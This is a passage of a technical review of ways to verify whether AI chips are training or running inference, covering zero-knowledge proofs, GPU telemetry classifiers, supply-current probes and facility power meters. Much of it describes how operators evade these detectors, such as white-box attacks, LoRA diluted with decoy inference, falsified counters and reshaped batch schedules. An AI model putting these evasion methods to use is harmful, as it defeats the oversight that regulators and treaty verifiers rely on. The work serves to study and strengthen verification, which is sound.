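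For training that updates all the weights, the largest model in *zkLLMPoT*'s comparison of earlier systems is an image classifier with only 10.1 million parameters. Kaizen, a system from 2024, took 882 seconds to prove one training iteration on this model, plus 218 seconds to commit to the weights. At that rate, proving the 78,000 steps in Jia and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs would take more than two years. Srivastava and colleagues cite 22 minutes per iteration for Kaizen and report 6 seconds for their own method on a comparable task.

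Proofs can cover larger models when training changes only an adapter. *VeriLoRA* (2025) proved single fine-tuning steps on models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Each step used one training example and updated adapters on only one type of weight matrix. Proving took 122 to 249 seconds, and the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. According to Xia and colleagues, proving takes about 1,000 times as long as the step itself.

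When they ran the code themselves with 2,048 tokens, a step on a 13-billion-parameter model took 327 seconds. In their tests, verification took 14–31% of the proving time, whereas *VeriLoRA* reports less than 4 seconds for every model. A verifier planning to check many steps should probably budget for 14–31% of the proving time.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* reports faster proofs, at 16.8 seconds per step for small adapters and 31.2 seconds for adapters twice the size. With small adapters, a 10,000-step run would take about two days to prove, and the verifier could check the combined proof in a fraction of a second. Updating only the adapters cuts the number of equations about tenfold. Xia and colleagues found no base model size in the paper, so its speed is hard to compare with VeriLoRA's.

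| Method | Largest model trained | Cost reported | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded rounding (Srivastava and colleagues) | 117 million parameters | 1.2–1.4 times the training time, 1.3–1.7 for the auditor | Large logs; auditor sees weights and data |
| Fixed-order kernels (Arun and colleagues) | 1 billion in full, 8 billion with LoRA | 1.7–4.7 times the training time for 1 billion, 2.3 for 8 billion | FP32 on a single GPU |
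| Zero-knowledge proof, all weights (Kaizen) | 10.1 million | 882 seconds per iteration | Far too slow for language models |
| Zero-knowledge proof, adapters only (VeriLoRA) | 13 billion, most of them fixed | About 1,000 times the step | One example per step |

Sampling doesn't make cryptographic proofs of pretraining practical. If proving a step takes 1,000 times as much compute as the step itself, proving a random 1% of a run takes ten times as much compute as the run. Proofs of fine-tuning are much closer to practical use, since a short run on a small dataset may have only a few thousand steps.

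Even a proof that takes little compute might not match a weight snapshot. Xia and colleagues measured systems that first convert the model to integers or fixed-point numbers. That arithmetic is exact, so the proof has no reproduction error, but the resulting weights would differ slightly from those an accelerator computes in BF16 or FP8. Connecting the proof to the logged shard would require the prover to train in the proof's number format, or the verifier to accept a tolerance again.

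## Telling training from inference by the chip's own counters

Weight snapshots need new firmware, and checking training records takes a lot of storage and computation. Reading a chip's telemetry counters is much easier. NVIDIA chips already report their power draw, temperature and memory use through the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML), and the readings contain no weights, data or code. If the readings differ reliably between training and inference, a verifier could monitor every chip in a facility continuously and reserve the more demanding checks for suspicious ones. Rahman and Tajdari published an extensive test of this idea in June 2026.

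### What the nine counters show

Their detector uses nine counters, which it reads once a second. The table gives the usual pattern for each, though there are many exceptions.

| Counter | Training | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Power draw | High during the forward and backward passes, lower while chips wait for gradients | High while reading prompts, lower while generating text |
| GPU utilization (share of time the chip is running any program) | Steady, with dips while it waits for data or other chips | Follows demand, and can be near 100% even when generation leaves most arithmetic units idle |
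| Memory utilization (share of time the chip is reading or writing its memory) | Varies with the phase of the step | High during generation |
| Memory used | Climbs as the program allocates gradients and optimizer state, then stays level | Weights plus the key-value cache, for which many servers reserve space at the start |
| Temperature | Follows power with a delay | Follows power with a delay |
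| Processor clock and memory clock (two counters) | Processor clock may drop when the chip reaches its power or heat limit | Less likely to drop during generation |
| Data sent to and received from the host (two counters) | Batches of examples in, checkpoints out | Mostly small amounts of text |

Averages of these readings overlap too much to distinguish training from other workloads. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 non-training configurations on an H100 and calculated the arithmetic intensity of each, which is the number of operations per byte moved to or from memory. For 101 of them (35%), it fell within the range for training. Processing prompts in 32-bit precision matched training almost exactly.

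The detector therefore relies heavily on how the readings change over time. A training run repeats the same step, so its readings tend to repeat too, while users' requests arrive irregularly. However, one reading per second can't resolve a cycle shorter than two seconds. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), which models a whole facility's power use, puts a training step at about one second. The counters can't separate the phases of a step that short, so the detector has to use slower patterns, such as pauses to load data or save a checkpoint.

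### The experiments

Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop chip with 6 gigabytes of memory to the B200, a data-center chip with 192. Of these runs, 446 were ordinary training, including runs on language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, 421 were disguised training, and 352 were inference. In the remaining 185, the chip was idle or doing other work, such as scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining or video rendering. The runs took about 65 hours in total, so the average run lasted under three minutes.

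Their software divides the readings into windows, usually 30 seconds long, and calculates 166 statistics for each. These include the average power, the spread of the memory readings, and how closely the power curve resembles itself a few seconds later. A random forest then classifies the window by a vote among 400 decision trees, each of which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the statistics. The forest was right 98.2% of the time, compared with 89.8% for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each statistic a fixed weight, which suggests that combinations of readings matter.

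The version intended for real use first decides whether the workload is machine learning and, if so, then decides whether it is training. For the second decision, the forest doesn't receive the absolute levels of power, memory use or clock speed, so an operator can't fool it just by matching the power level of a chip that does inference.

The 98.2% accuracy is for the whole corpus. The forest recognized 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others as training. Rahman and Tajdari present this as the result without an adversary, but the windows come from 1,396 of the 1,404 runs, so hundreds of disguised runs must be among them. The forest had also trained on other runs of the same kinds.

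In tests that used only undisguised workloads and left one out of the training data at a time, the forest averaged 97.6% accuracy on the missing workload. After training on eight GPU models, it was at least 99.4% accurate on the ninth. But a forest trained on only one consumer GPU often scored below 50% on data-center chips, so a verifier would need recordings from a good variety of hardware.

### Five rounds of evasion

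In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari then devised new ways to disguise training, tested them against the existing detector, and retrained it with the new examples. They tried 20 families of strategies in total. To estimate how well the detector would handle unforeseen strategies, they held out one family at a time, trained the detector on the rest, and tested it on the one held out.

| Round | Class of evasion | Detected before retraining | Detected after retraining, strategy held back |
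|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manipulating how hard the chip works | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory, or imitating other work | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Passing off training as inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4 | Combined methods on one chip | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4 | Spreading the disguise over several chips | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
| 5 | White-box: the evader has studied the detector | 6–100% | 43–87% |

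Once the forest had trained on examples of a strategy, it detected that strategy every time. For strategies held out of training, its detection rate averaged 95.2% over the 18 families that didn't involve studying the detector, and 92.2% over all 20.

These averages weight every family equally, but an evader would choose the one that works best. Without white-box knowledge, an evader's best choice was a form of utilization manipulation, which the detector caught 59% of the time. With white-box knowledge, the best choice was LoRA fine-tuning mixed with inference, which the detector caught 43% of the time. LoRA updates so few parameters that it leaves little trace, and the surrounding inference hides much of that trace. The detector caught white-box fine-tuning of the full model 87% of the time.

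Training on several chips was much harder to hide, because the chips have to exchange gradients and other data. Rahman and Tajdari say the forest learned to recognize this traffic on NVLink, the fast connection between NVIDIA chips. None of the nine counters measures NVLink traffic, so the forest must have detected it indirectly, perhaps from its effects on power and memory use. For a compute cap, this is the most encouraging result in the paper, since a run near the cap needs many chips. But the tests used at most eight chips in one server, and none of the multi-chip strategies was white-box. All the disguises used the PyTorch library, and an operator that wrote its own low-level programs for the chip would have finer control over the readings.

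Gargiulo and Kulp point out that disguising training by mixing it with inference reduces training throughput. If training gets a tenth of the chips' time, a run that 1,000 H100s could finish in 29 days takes about 290 days. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that such slowdowns are unviable at frontier scale, but they don't report how much each strategy slowed training. A tenfold delay would probably be ruinous for a company racing its competitors, but a patient state might accept it, particularly since the inference that hides the training can be useful work that the state would have done anyway. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests a related case, in which training uses the capacity that declared inference leaves spare.

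Some disguises also raised power use elsewhere in the machine. When Rahman and Tajdari compared a desktop chip's power counter with a meter at the wall socket, the two agreed well for ordinary workloads. But several disguises made the host processor work harder, so the rest of the computer drew 180–230 watts, compared with 68–80 watts during undisguised workloads. The chip's own counters couldn't show this difference.

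### Does energy use give training away?

Rahman and Tajdari expect the detector to keep its advantage because training uses three times as much energy per token as inference, and an evader can't avoid that. They suggest energy may become more important to detection as evaders learn to manipulate everything else.

But a power counter measures energy per second, and without a token count the monitor can't convert that into energy per token. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on a model with 8 billion parameters and draws 700 watts, whether it is processing prompts or training:

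| | Processing prompts | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per token | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 4.8 × 10¹⁰ |
| Tokens per second | 25,000 | 8,300 |
| Energy per token | 0.028 joules | 0.084 joules |
| Power reading | 700 watts | 700 watts |

In this example, training on a token takes three times as much energy as inference but also three times as long, so the power reading is the same. Real workloads wouldn't match this exactly, but training and inference both consist mostly of large matrix multiplications that keep the chip busy.

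Inference does often draw less power than training in practice, according to measurements from Microsoft's data centers cited by Rahman and Tajdari. This is probably because generating text leaves the arithmetic units idle while data arrives from memory. A service that mainly reads long documents and gives short answers would spend more of its time processing prompts, so its power use would look more like that of training, while training at a reduced pace would look more like generation.

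The detector's design also makes it hard to attribute its success to energy. Rahman and Tajdari added cumulative energy to the statistics in round 3 to catch training disguised as inference, but the version intended for real use distinguishes training from inference by the shape and rhythm of the readings. An evader may be able to change the rhythm while still updating the weights.

Energy would be better evidence if the verifier had a reliable count of the tokens served. At 700 watts, the chip in the example uses about 60 megajoules a day. If its operator could prove that it had processed 1.08 billion prompt tokens, that would account for 30 megajoules, and the other 30 would be enough to train on 360 million tokens. The constraint that Rahman and Tajdari describe can therefore set an upper limit on hidden training, but that limit is only as reliable as the token count.

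### False alarms among 10,000 chips

A false-alarm rate of 3.06% is high for a detector that has to watch a whole data center. If 10,000 chips are all doing honest inference, it wrongly flags about 306 of them in each 30-second window. A day has 2,880 windows, so the detector would raise about 880,000 false flags a day.

A flag is also less likely to be correct when training is rare. In the experiments, 62% of the runs were training, and about 97% of the flagged windows contained training. If only 100 of the 10,000 chips are training, the detector flags 99 of them and about 303 of the other 9,900, so about three in four flags are wrong.

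The forest gives each window a probability of training, and the verifier can choose the threshold for raising a flag. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for secret training to set a low threshold and accept more false alarms, and a cloud provider to set a higher one to avoid bothering its customers. For 10,000 chips to produce less than one false flag a day, the false-flag rate would have to be below one in 29 million windows. The corpus contains 26,496 windows, far too few to show whether any threshold achieves this or how much training such a threshold would miss.

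Combining several windows would reduce errors. For example, the verifier could act only if at least 3 of 10 consecutive windows look like training. If errors in different windows were independent, it would wrongly suspect about 29 of 10,000 honest chips in each five-minute period. If each window had a 43% chance of exposing white-box LoRA, the verifier would still catch it about 87% of the time. Watching for an hour would greatly reduce both false alarms and missed training.

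The errors are probably not independent. An inference workload that resembles training in one window is likely to resemble it in the next, and an operator may run the same workload on thousands of chips. The results for different window lengths also suggest that the errors are not independent. Accuracy was 98.15% with 5-second windows and never rose above 99.0%, even with windows 24 times as long. If most errors were random noise, that much extra data should have removed more of them.

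In the worst case, the same 306 honest chips would be flagged in every window, which might be manageable because the verifier could investigate them once, perhaps with weight snapshots, and add their workload to the detector's examples. A more radical option is to model only the work the operator has declared and treat any departure from it as suspicious. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* does this with measurements of electric current, and so needs no examples of training or evasion, but the quality of the recordings of declared work limits how reliable its check can be. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* also uses a detector built around one class of workload, but applies it to a GPU's power readings.

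The 3.06% false-alarm rate may not hold at a real facility, because the corpus contains no inference servers handling many users at once. Most chips at an inference-only site would probably be doing that work. Retraining against disguises could also raise the rate, because the detector learns to flag readings that look like inference. After the white-box round, Rahman and Tajdari collected more examples of genuine language-model inference, but they do not report the false-alarm rate for each round.

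### When the evader knows the detector

Rahman and Tajdari call the white-box round a "disaster scenario for governance". They compare it to a developer that infiltrates the regulator, steals the classifier and designs its workload to defeat it. The comparison is reasonable for a regulator that supervises private companies and keeps its detector secret. Rahman and Tajdari have published their own detector so that other researchers can attack it.

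In an agreement between states that distrust each other, an evader would probably know the detector from the start, without having to steal it. Neither state would want a rival's unexamined software beside its most valuable chips or accept an accusation based on an algorithm it couldn't check, so both would insist on inspecting the detector before signing. If so, white-box evasion is the normal case, and the 98.2% figure is weak evidence of how far such an agreement could rely on the detector.

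This seems right, and even the range of 43–87% looks optimistic, because those figures come from a detector that had already trained on other white-box strategies. Against the round 4 detector, which the evader had studied, detection fell as low as 6%. The defender in the experiment then saw the successful strategies and retrained, but a real verifier wouldn't have examples from an evader it never caught.

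Rahman and Tajdari argue that a detector becomes much harder to beat once it has learned a few white-box tricks. They also say that more than one round of white-box evasion is needed to find out whether this continues or whether an evader with white-box access can always win.

A verifier could publish its method but keep some details secret, such as which chips and periods it will examine most closely. It could also store the readings and reanalyze them whenever the detector improved, so an evader would have to fool future detectors as well as the current one. This would deter an evader who would still be hurt by exposure years later, but not one who only needed to stay hidden until the run finished. Storage would not be an obstacle, because at 4 bytes per reading, nine counters produce about 3 megabytes per chip per day, or 31 gigabytes per day for 10,000 chips.

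How much the weakness matters depends on the rule. A small LoRA run on one chip would violate an inference-only rule, and the detector might well miss it. The same run would add almost nothing to the total under a compute cap.

### Counters inside each program

NVIDIA's profiling tools can measure far more than NVML does, including the operations and memory traffic of each kernel. In *Wave*, Xu, Gong and colleagues (2026) used such counters to check what model a chip is running without looking at the model's weights. Rahman and Tajdari report that their system identifies inference workloads with 87–93% accuracy from 24 counters.

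The published code, sept-usc's *Wave*, tests claims about a model's size. One test covers a cloud customer who has paid for a model of at least a certain size. The software searches for a smaller model that would produce the same counter readings, and if it finds one, the claim fails. Another test checks an upper limit on size, including cases where the operator splits the layers into smaller operations to make the model look smaller. Both tests are useful for checking what a facility says it is running, but neither can tell training from inference.

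The main obstacle is that profiling slows the job down. Rahman and Tajdari put the overhead at 1,200–5,300%, so a job takes 13 to 54 times as long while the profiler is running. Profiling one second's worth of normal work every hour would take only 0.3% to 1.5% of the chip's time, but the operator would notice the slowdown at once and could stop any hidden work until the profiling ended.

### Tests for a machine that nobody trusts

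All of Rahman and Tajdari's results depend on the counter readings being genuine. In Manifund's *adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, which describes a follow-up project, Rahman acknowledges that weaknesses in NVIDIA's libraries and in operating systems could let an evader insert false readings.

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, avoid the counters altogether. They assume that an evader may control both the chip and its host, so the verifier sends the chip unpredictable tasks and times the answers. A chip that is secretly doing other work should answer late. They tried four kinds of task:

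- Hash puzzles, which require a great many guesses in parallel and a lot of memory traffic.
- Long chains of squarings, which the chip has to do in order, so adding more processors doesn't shorten a chain.
- Large matrix multiplications, which occupy the tensor cores, the part of the chip that does most of the work in neural networks.
- A memory test, in which the verifier first fills part of the chip's memory with random data. It later requests a hash that depends on that data, and the answer takes longer if the operator has moved the data elsewhere to make room.

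The tests did respond to hidden work. On a T4, an older NVIDIA chip, hash puzzles took longer while a language model with 1.1 billion parameters was running, and longer still with one of 7 billion. Matrix puzzles on an H100 also slowed down more when the competing model was larger. The memory test used 60 gigabytes of random data on an H100, and answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the host's memory instead. A model with 72 billion parameters forced some of the data off the chip and visibly delayed the answers.

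These experiments detected a busy processor or a full memory. All the competing workloads were language models doing inference, so there is no evidence that the tests can distinguish training. There is some reason to doubt that they can, because prompt processing uses the hardware much as training does. Monfared and colleagues also leave the choice of thresholds to future work and give no rates for false alarms or missed detections. They describe the measurements as indications of use rather than proofs.

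The tests would be more useful for checking a claim that a chip is idle, but the verifier would still need to know which chip produced the response. Monfared and colleagues propose identifying the type of chip from small rounding differences between GPU models. This method can't distinguish two chips of the same model, so an idle H100 could be used to produce the response in place of a busy one.

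These tests would burden honest operators too. The three processor tests run continuously, which uses extra power and slows the chip's legitimate work. The memory test runs only occasionally and hardly affected speed, but its random data took up 60 of the H100's 80 gigabytes. A model with 70 billion parameters and 2-byte weights would then need at least seven chips instead of two.

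## Telling training from inference by power measured outside the chip

Gargiulo and Kulp point out that any classifier that relies on a chip's counters fails if the operator falsifies them, for example by replaying old readings from a permitted job. A verifier can avoid this by clamping its own sensor around the cable that powers the chip. The operator could then change the readings only by changing what the chip does or tampering with the sensor.

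The verifier gives up a lot of information in exchange, because it gets one signal instead of nine, with no direct reading of memory use, temperature, clock speed or traffic with the host. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe doesn't measure average power, because it responds only to changes in the current faster than about 34 cycles per second. But it delivered nearly 10 million readings a second, while Rahman and Tajdari read their counters once a second. The verifier also needs physical access to the chips, probably with continuous monitoring on site.

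### The optimizer update in the supply current

Gargiulo and Kulp used a Rogowski coil, a flexible loop that picks up the magnetic field around a wire. They clamped it around the supply cables of one H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work. Of these, 680 covered 17 open models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each run in four ways: inference, full fine-tuning, LoRA, and gradient accumulation, which adds up the gradients from several batches before a single update. The remaining 250 covered 25 other conditions, such as sorting, Fourier transforms and an idle chip.

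A random forest then classified the recordings as training, inference or non-AI work. It used 30 statistics, most of which measured how strongly the current fluctuated at different frequencies. It was 97% accurate on models absent from its training data, compared with 55% for always guessing "training".

The optimizer update is the clearest sign of training, because the chip's arithmetic units mostly wait for memory while it runs. With Adam and ordinary mixed precision, the update reads and writes about 28 bytes per parameter. For a model with 8 billion parameters, that is 224 gigabytes, which takes an H200 about 47 milliseconds, while the arithmetic alone would take only a few milliseconds. In the recording, the update appears as a short quiet period in which most of the remaining signal is slow fluctuations.

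The inference recordings contain only the forward passes used to read prompts, with no text generation. In one respect this makes the test harder, because these passes closely resemble the forward pass in training. But text generation, like an optimizer update, keeps the arithmetic units waiting for memory, so the detector might confuse the two, and the experiment can't show whether it would. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* uses recordings that are closer to real use, with episodes of training hidden in declared serving.

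Gargiulo and Kulp also made sure that every training recording contained at least one complete update. A large run could easily take more than five seconds per update, so a verifier would need longer recordings to be sure of capturing a complete one.

At 2 bytes per reading, the probe would produce about 1.7 terabytes per chip per day. But the detector was still 94.6% accurate at only 38,000 readings a second, which would produce less than 7 gigabytes a day. A prover might also more readily accept a slower probe, since attackers have used physical side channels to recover the structure and weights of neural networks.

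### Disguised training on one chip

Gargiulo and Kulp made another 680 recordings of training disguised as inference, using four strategies on all 17 models. The detection ranges in the table are 95% intervals across the models. The throughput figures come from four of the models and compare each disguise with ordinary full fine-tuning.

| Disguise | Detected after learning from ordinary recordings only | Detected after also learning from the other three disguises | Training throughput lost |
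|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting up the optimizer update | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
| Throttling | 74–92% | 100% | 39–42% |
| Diluting training with decoy inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 48–56% |
| Diluting LoRA with decoy inference | 30–74% | 48–88% | 34–69% |
| Diluted LoRA, with an added rule | 90–100% | 98–100% | 34–69% |

A run takes 1.4 times as long with a 28% loss of throughput and 3.3 times as long with a 69% loss. For diluted LoRA, these figures understate how much the disguise slows training, because undisguised LoRA is usually much faster than full fine-tuning.

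Diluted LoRA was hard to detect because the update took up only about 1% of each recording, too little to shift statistics calculated over the full five seconds. The added rule looks for the quiet spell itself:

depth of dip = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average of the current's strength) / (median strength)

The detector reclassifies a recording from inference to training if the dip is deep enough and more than half of the signal's power during the dip is below 10 kilohertz. The second condition excludes moments when the chip is idle, which have more high-frequency noise. Diluted LoRA recordings typically had a dip depth of about 0.68, compared with thresholds of 0.32 to 0.47.

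The rise to at least 98% is impressive, but Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule specifically to catch diluted LoRA, so the result doesn't show how well the rule would catch a disguise they hadn't foreseen. Evaders who knew the rule would try to make the dip less visible, and nobody has measured what they would have to give up to do so. Gargiulo and Kulp also set the threshold so that the rule added no false alarms on their own recordings. When they set it on some recordings and tested it on others, the rule added 0.6 percentage points of false alarms for the detector trained only on ordinary recordings, and 2.5 for the one also trained on disguises. Among 10,000 chips doing only allowed work, 2.5 points would mean 250 extra false alarms every five seconds.

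The detection rate for diluted LoRA compares well with the 43% that Rahman and Tajdari found for a similar disguise, but their evader had studied the detector. Gargiulo and Kulp say their own attacks are not a comprehensive test.

### The rhythm of a whole facility

An agreement may not allow inspectors to fit a probe to every chip, so in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated a meter on the facility's power supply. Such a meter might take about ten readings a second, too few to pick out an optimizer update that lasts 50 milliseconds.

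It could still detect the rhythm of a large training run, because all the chips draw less power at the same time when they exchange gradients. The simulation uses the model of training from Ko and Zhu's study of grid stability, *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025). In that model, a cycle lasts about a second, computation takes up 55–80% of it, and power falls by about 30% during the exchange.

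Synchronization makes this signal large. If the power use of 10,000 chips rises and falls together, the total swing is 10,000 times that of one chip. The fluctuations of independent inference servers partly cancel out, so 10,000 servers together fluctuate only about 100 times as much as one. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) explains that when a single job runs across several campuses, each campus's power use follows the same cycle.

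The cycle in a real training run's power draw is harder to detect than a perfectly steady one because its rate drifts. Every step has to wait for the slowest chip, and overheating or a congested network link can slow a run by tens of percent for anywhere from tens of seconds to hours. In the simulation, a standard test for a single fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with a steady rate, but only 23% when the rate typically wandered by 0.4 hertz (cycles per second).

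Kimpson, Baker and Graham adapted a tracker from sonar and gravitational-wave research that can follow a drifting rate. It works like this:

1. Cut five minutes of power readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each.
2. In each frame, measure how strongly the power fluctuates at each of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz.
3. Divide each strength by the median for its frame and take the logarithm. A typical frequency scores about zero, and one that stands out scores higher.
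4. Choose one frequency in each frame so that the total score is as high as possible, after subtracting one point for every step up or down the list of frequencies between one frame and the next.
5. Divide the result by the number of frames, and report training if it exceeds a threshold that only 1% of simulated honest facilities reach.

In symbols, the final score is:

V = (1/N) · max [Σ L(j, kⱼ) − Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁|]

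Here N is the number of frames, kⱼ is the frequency chosen in frame j, and L(j, kⱼ) is that frequency's score from the third step. The Viterbi algorithm finds the best sequence of frequencies without trying every sequence.

The one-point penalty separates a drifting rhythm from noise. If a training run's frequency is 20 times as strong as the median, it scores ln 20, or about 3, in every frame. Following it one step up or down subtracts only one point, so the score still rises. In noise, the strongest frequency jumps around at random, and the penalties for following it exceed the points gained.

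The tracker caught every simulated run with a drift of up to 0.4 hertz, and 96% of runs with a drift of 1.5 hertz. The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Averaging over a full second reduced detection to 32%, because it blends the high-power and low-power parts of the cycle.

The tracker's search range may be too narrow for the largest runs. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites measured power swings with periods from one second to tens of seconds. For example, training a model with 400 billion parameters on 16 million tokens per step would take about 6 seconds per step on 16,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. That is 0.17 hertz, below the tracker's lower limit of 0.3 hertz. The tracker might still detect faster overtones of the cycle, but Kimpson, Baker and Graham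 did not test this. A verifier could search lower frequencies by using longer frames.

### What hiding the rhythm costs

Kimpson, Baker and Graham assumed that the operator knows the detector, its threshold and the meter's specification. They tested eight strategies for reshaping the training schedule, most at several strengths, for 46 settings in total. The tracker detected at least 95% of runs in 43 of these settings. The fixed-frequency tests did much worse, missing a large fraction of runs under seven of the eight strategies.

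Only two strategies worked against the tracker. Inserting idle time between steps hid at most 24% of five-minute windows, and at that setting training took 159% more time per token. The other strategy, extreme variation in the amount of work per step, did not reduce throughput because the chips never sat idle.

Training on very large batches makes the model learn less from each token, because beyond some size the extra accuracy in the gradient is worth little. By a common rule of thumb, an update on B batches makes a fraction B/(B + N) of the progress of an update on all the data, where N depends on the model and the data. If N is 14, about what Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured, an update on 8 batches makes 36% of the full progress and one on 64 batches makes 82%. The larger update uses eight times the data, so it makes only 28% as much progress per token.

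The researchers measured how much the strategy hindered training by training a language model with 30 million parameters on 400 million tokens. One version of the strategy raised the average batch size, and the other kept it unchanged.

| Average batch size | Five-minute windows hidden | Extra computation to reach the same loss | Runs caught within an hour | Within six hours | Within a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
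| Raised | 55% | 267% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Unchanged | 73% | 93% | 44% | 75% | 87% |

Retuning the optimizer lowered the 93% overhead to 81%. Overheads this large would hurt a developer with limited chips and use up much of any gain from cheating, but nobody knows whether they hold for frontier models. For the version with larger batches, the rule of thumb gives an overhead of 53% to 184% across a wide range of N, lowest when N is large. An operator whose ordinary batches are small compared with N would therefore lose less. The rule is only a rough guide, since at N = 14 it predicted 163% and the measured overhead was 267%.

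The verifier could do slightly better by adding up the evidence from all possible sequences of frequencies instead of using only the best one. This raised detection from 28% to 36% of windows for the version with unchanged average batch size.

### From five-minute windows to a whole day

A strategy can hide 73% of windows and still fail on 87% of days. If every window had an independent 27% chance of exposing the run, the chance of hiding for 12 windows in a row, or one hour, would be only about 2%, and hardly any run would stay hidden for a day.

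One reason that some do is that a verifier can't raise an alarm over a single suspicious window. Each window of an honest facility has a 1% chance of a false alarm, and a day has 288 windows, so about 94% of honest days would contain at least one. The verifier has to accumulate evidence, which Kimpson, Baker and Graham do with a running product. For each window, they find p, the share of simulated honest windows that score at least as high. They then multiply the product by:

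1 / (2√p)

A window that scores at the top 1% mark multiplies the product by 5, one at the top 25% mark leaves it unchanged, and the lowest possible score halves it. The verifier raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000, as it would after five windows in a row at the top 1% mark. At an honest facility the average multiplier is 1, so the chance of the product ever reaching 1,000 is at most one in 1,000. Over 2,000 simulated honest days, the test raised three false alarms.

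The other reason is that the windows of one run are not independent. Each simulated run kept the same underlying rate all day, and the disguise worked much better at some rates than at others. The 73% is therefore an average over runs the tracker caught often and runs it hardly ever caught. At the rates where the disguise worked best, the tracker flagged only 1–7% of windows, close to the 1% expected from an honest facility. Of the 200 simulated runs, 26 lasted the whole day. For 25 of these, the running product did not tend to grow, so this test would not catch them even after months.

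The 87% figure is probably too optimistic for an operator who knows the detector. The simulation chose each run's rate at random, but such an operator could choose a rate at which the disguise works well.

### Energy as a limit on hidden work

The way a facility's power draw rises and falls suggests what kind of work it is doing but not how much. Every operation uses energy, so total energy puts some limit on the amount of work, but *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found in tests on A100 chips that this limit is weak.

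The energy per operation ranged from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules, depending mostly on the number format. Among 16-bit operations, it varied by a factor of two depending on the values in the calculation. An operator can therefore do its declared work with values that take less energy and use the energy saved for hidden work. In one demonstration, two jobs used the same total energy, but one included hidden operations equal to 41% of what the chip could have done in that time at the declared precision.

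Kimpson and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, a verifier who knows which declared work ran and in what format still could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because an A100 performs 8-bit operations up to twice as fast as the declared 16-bit ones. It falls to 34% if the verifier can re-run the declared work at a known clock speed, but no method for confirming the clock speed is ready for use. Further assumptions about the hidden work and the chip's idle power reduce it to about 6%.

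### Other loads with a regular cycle

A regular cycle in power draw doesn't prove that a facility is training. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, three classifiers separated simulated training from simulated inference perfectly, but they also labeled five other loads as training at least 97% of the time. These included a program unrelated to machine learning that repeats a similar cycle, inference requests that arrive in regular bursts, and an oscillation in a chip's own power management. A real A100 shows this oscillation at 0.31–0.45 hertz whenever its workload varies.

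One of the five performs every part of a training step and then discards the new weights. A power meter can't distinguish this from training at any sampling rate, because the chip does the same work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham think an operator hiding a training run would have no reason to do this. But if a facility regularly set off alarms with harmless work, each alarm would be less informative, which might suit such an operator.

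The building's electrical equipment can oscillate too. *From Grid to Chip* (2026) lists real cases at about 11, 14.7 and 23 hertz. These frequencies are far above the tracker's range, but a slow meter could record them as slower oscillations. A meter that takes two instantaneous readings a second would record the 14.7-hertz oscillation as 0.7 hertz, well within the range for training. Averaging the power briefly before each reading would suppress most of this false signal. A verifier could also ignore a list of the facility's known oscillations, but an operator who knew the list could try to train at one of those frequencies.

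Operators may also smooth their power use for ordinary engineering reasons, since large swings can disturb the grid. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes software that runs dummy computations whenever the chips would otherwise wait for one another. In the simulation, filling the low-power phase this way did not hide any runs from the tracker. A battery or other energy store could do more by charging during the low-power phase and discharging during the high-power phase, leaving a flat load at the meter. The verifier would then have to put a meter between the store and the chips, or on the store itself. If the store is inside the racks, the verifier loses much of the convenience of measuring from outside.

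### Training without a regular cycle

The tracker is designed for runs in which all the chips wait for one another at every step. When the simulated chips were out of sync and their rate drifted, two of the three classifiers detected only 47% and 59% of recordings, although the third detected them all. In reinforcement learning, the chips that generate attempts may have no regular cycle, so only the chips that update the weights would show one.

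A small training run could also be hard to detect beside a large inference service. In the main simulation, the hidden run makes up 90% of the computing load. Kimpson, Baker and Graham also tested shares as low as 20% and detected no fewer runs, but they filled the rest of the load with smaller training and fine-tuning runs. In a separate test with unrelated work, the hidden run made up half the load. These results provide little evidence about whether the method would detect a run that uses 5% of a facility otherwise devoted to inference.

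Neither power study tested training that uses only forward passes. The chips in such a run can share a few measured losses or rewards instead of full gradients, so the low-power phase may almost disappear. There would also be no Adam update to detect. However, a method that shifts all the weights before each forward pass has to read and rewrite them in memory, which might produce another period of low supply current.

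### Measurements on real clusters

| | Gargiulo and Kulp | *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 1,610 recordings of one real H200 | Simulated power use of a facility |
| Position of the sensor | Supply cables of each chip | Supply to the facility or a rack |
| Readings per second | Nearly 10 million | 20, with 2 as the minimum |
| Sign of training | Optimizer update | Regular cycle of synchronized steps |
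| Time needed | 5 seconds | 5 minutes to a day |
| Main gap | No text generation, no other chips | No measured facility data |

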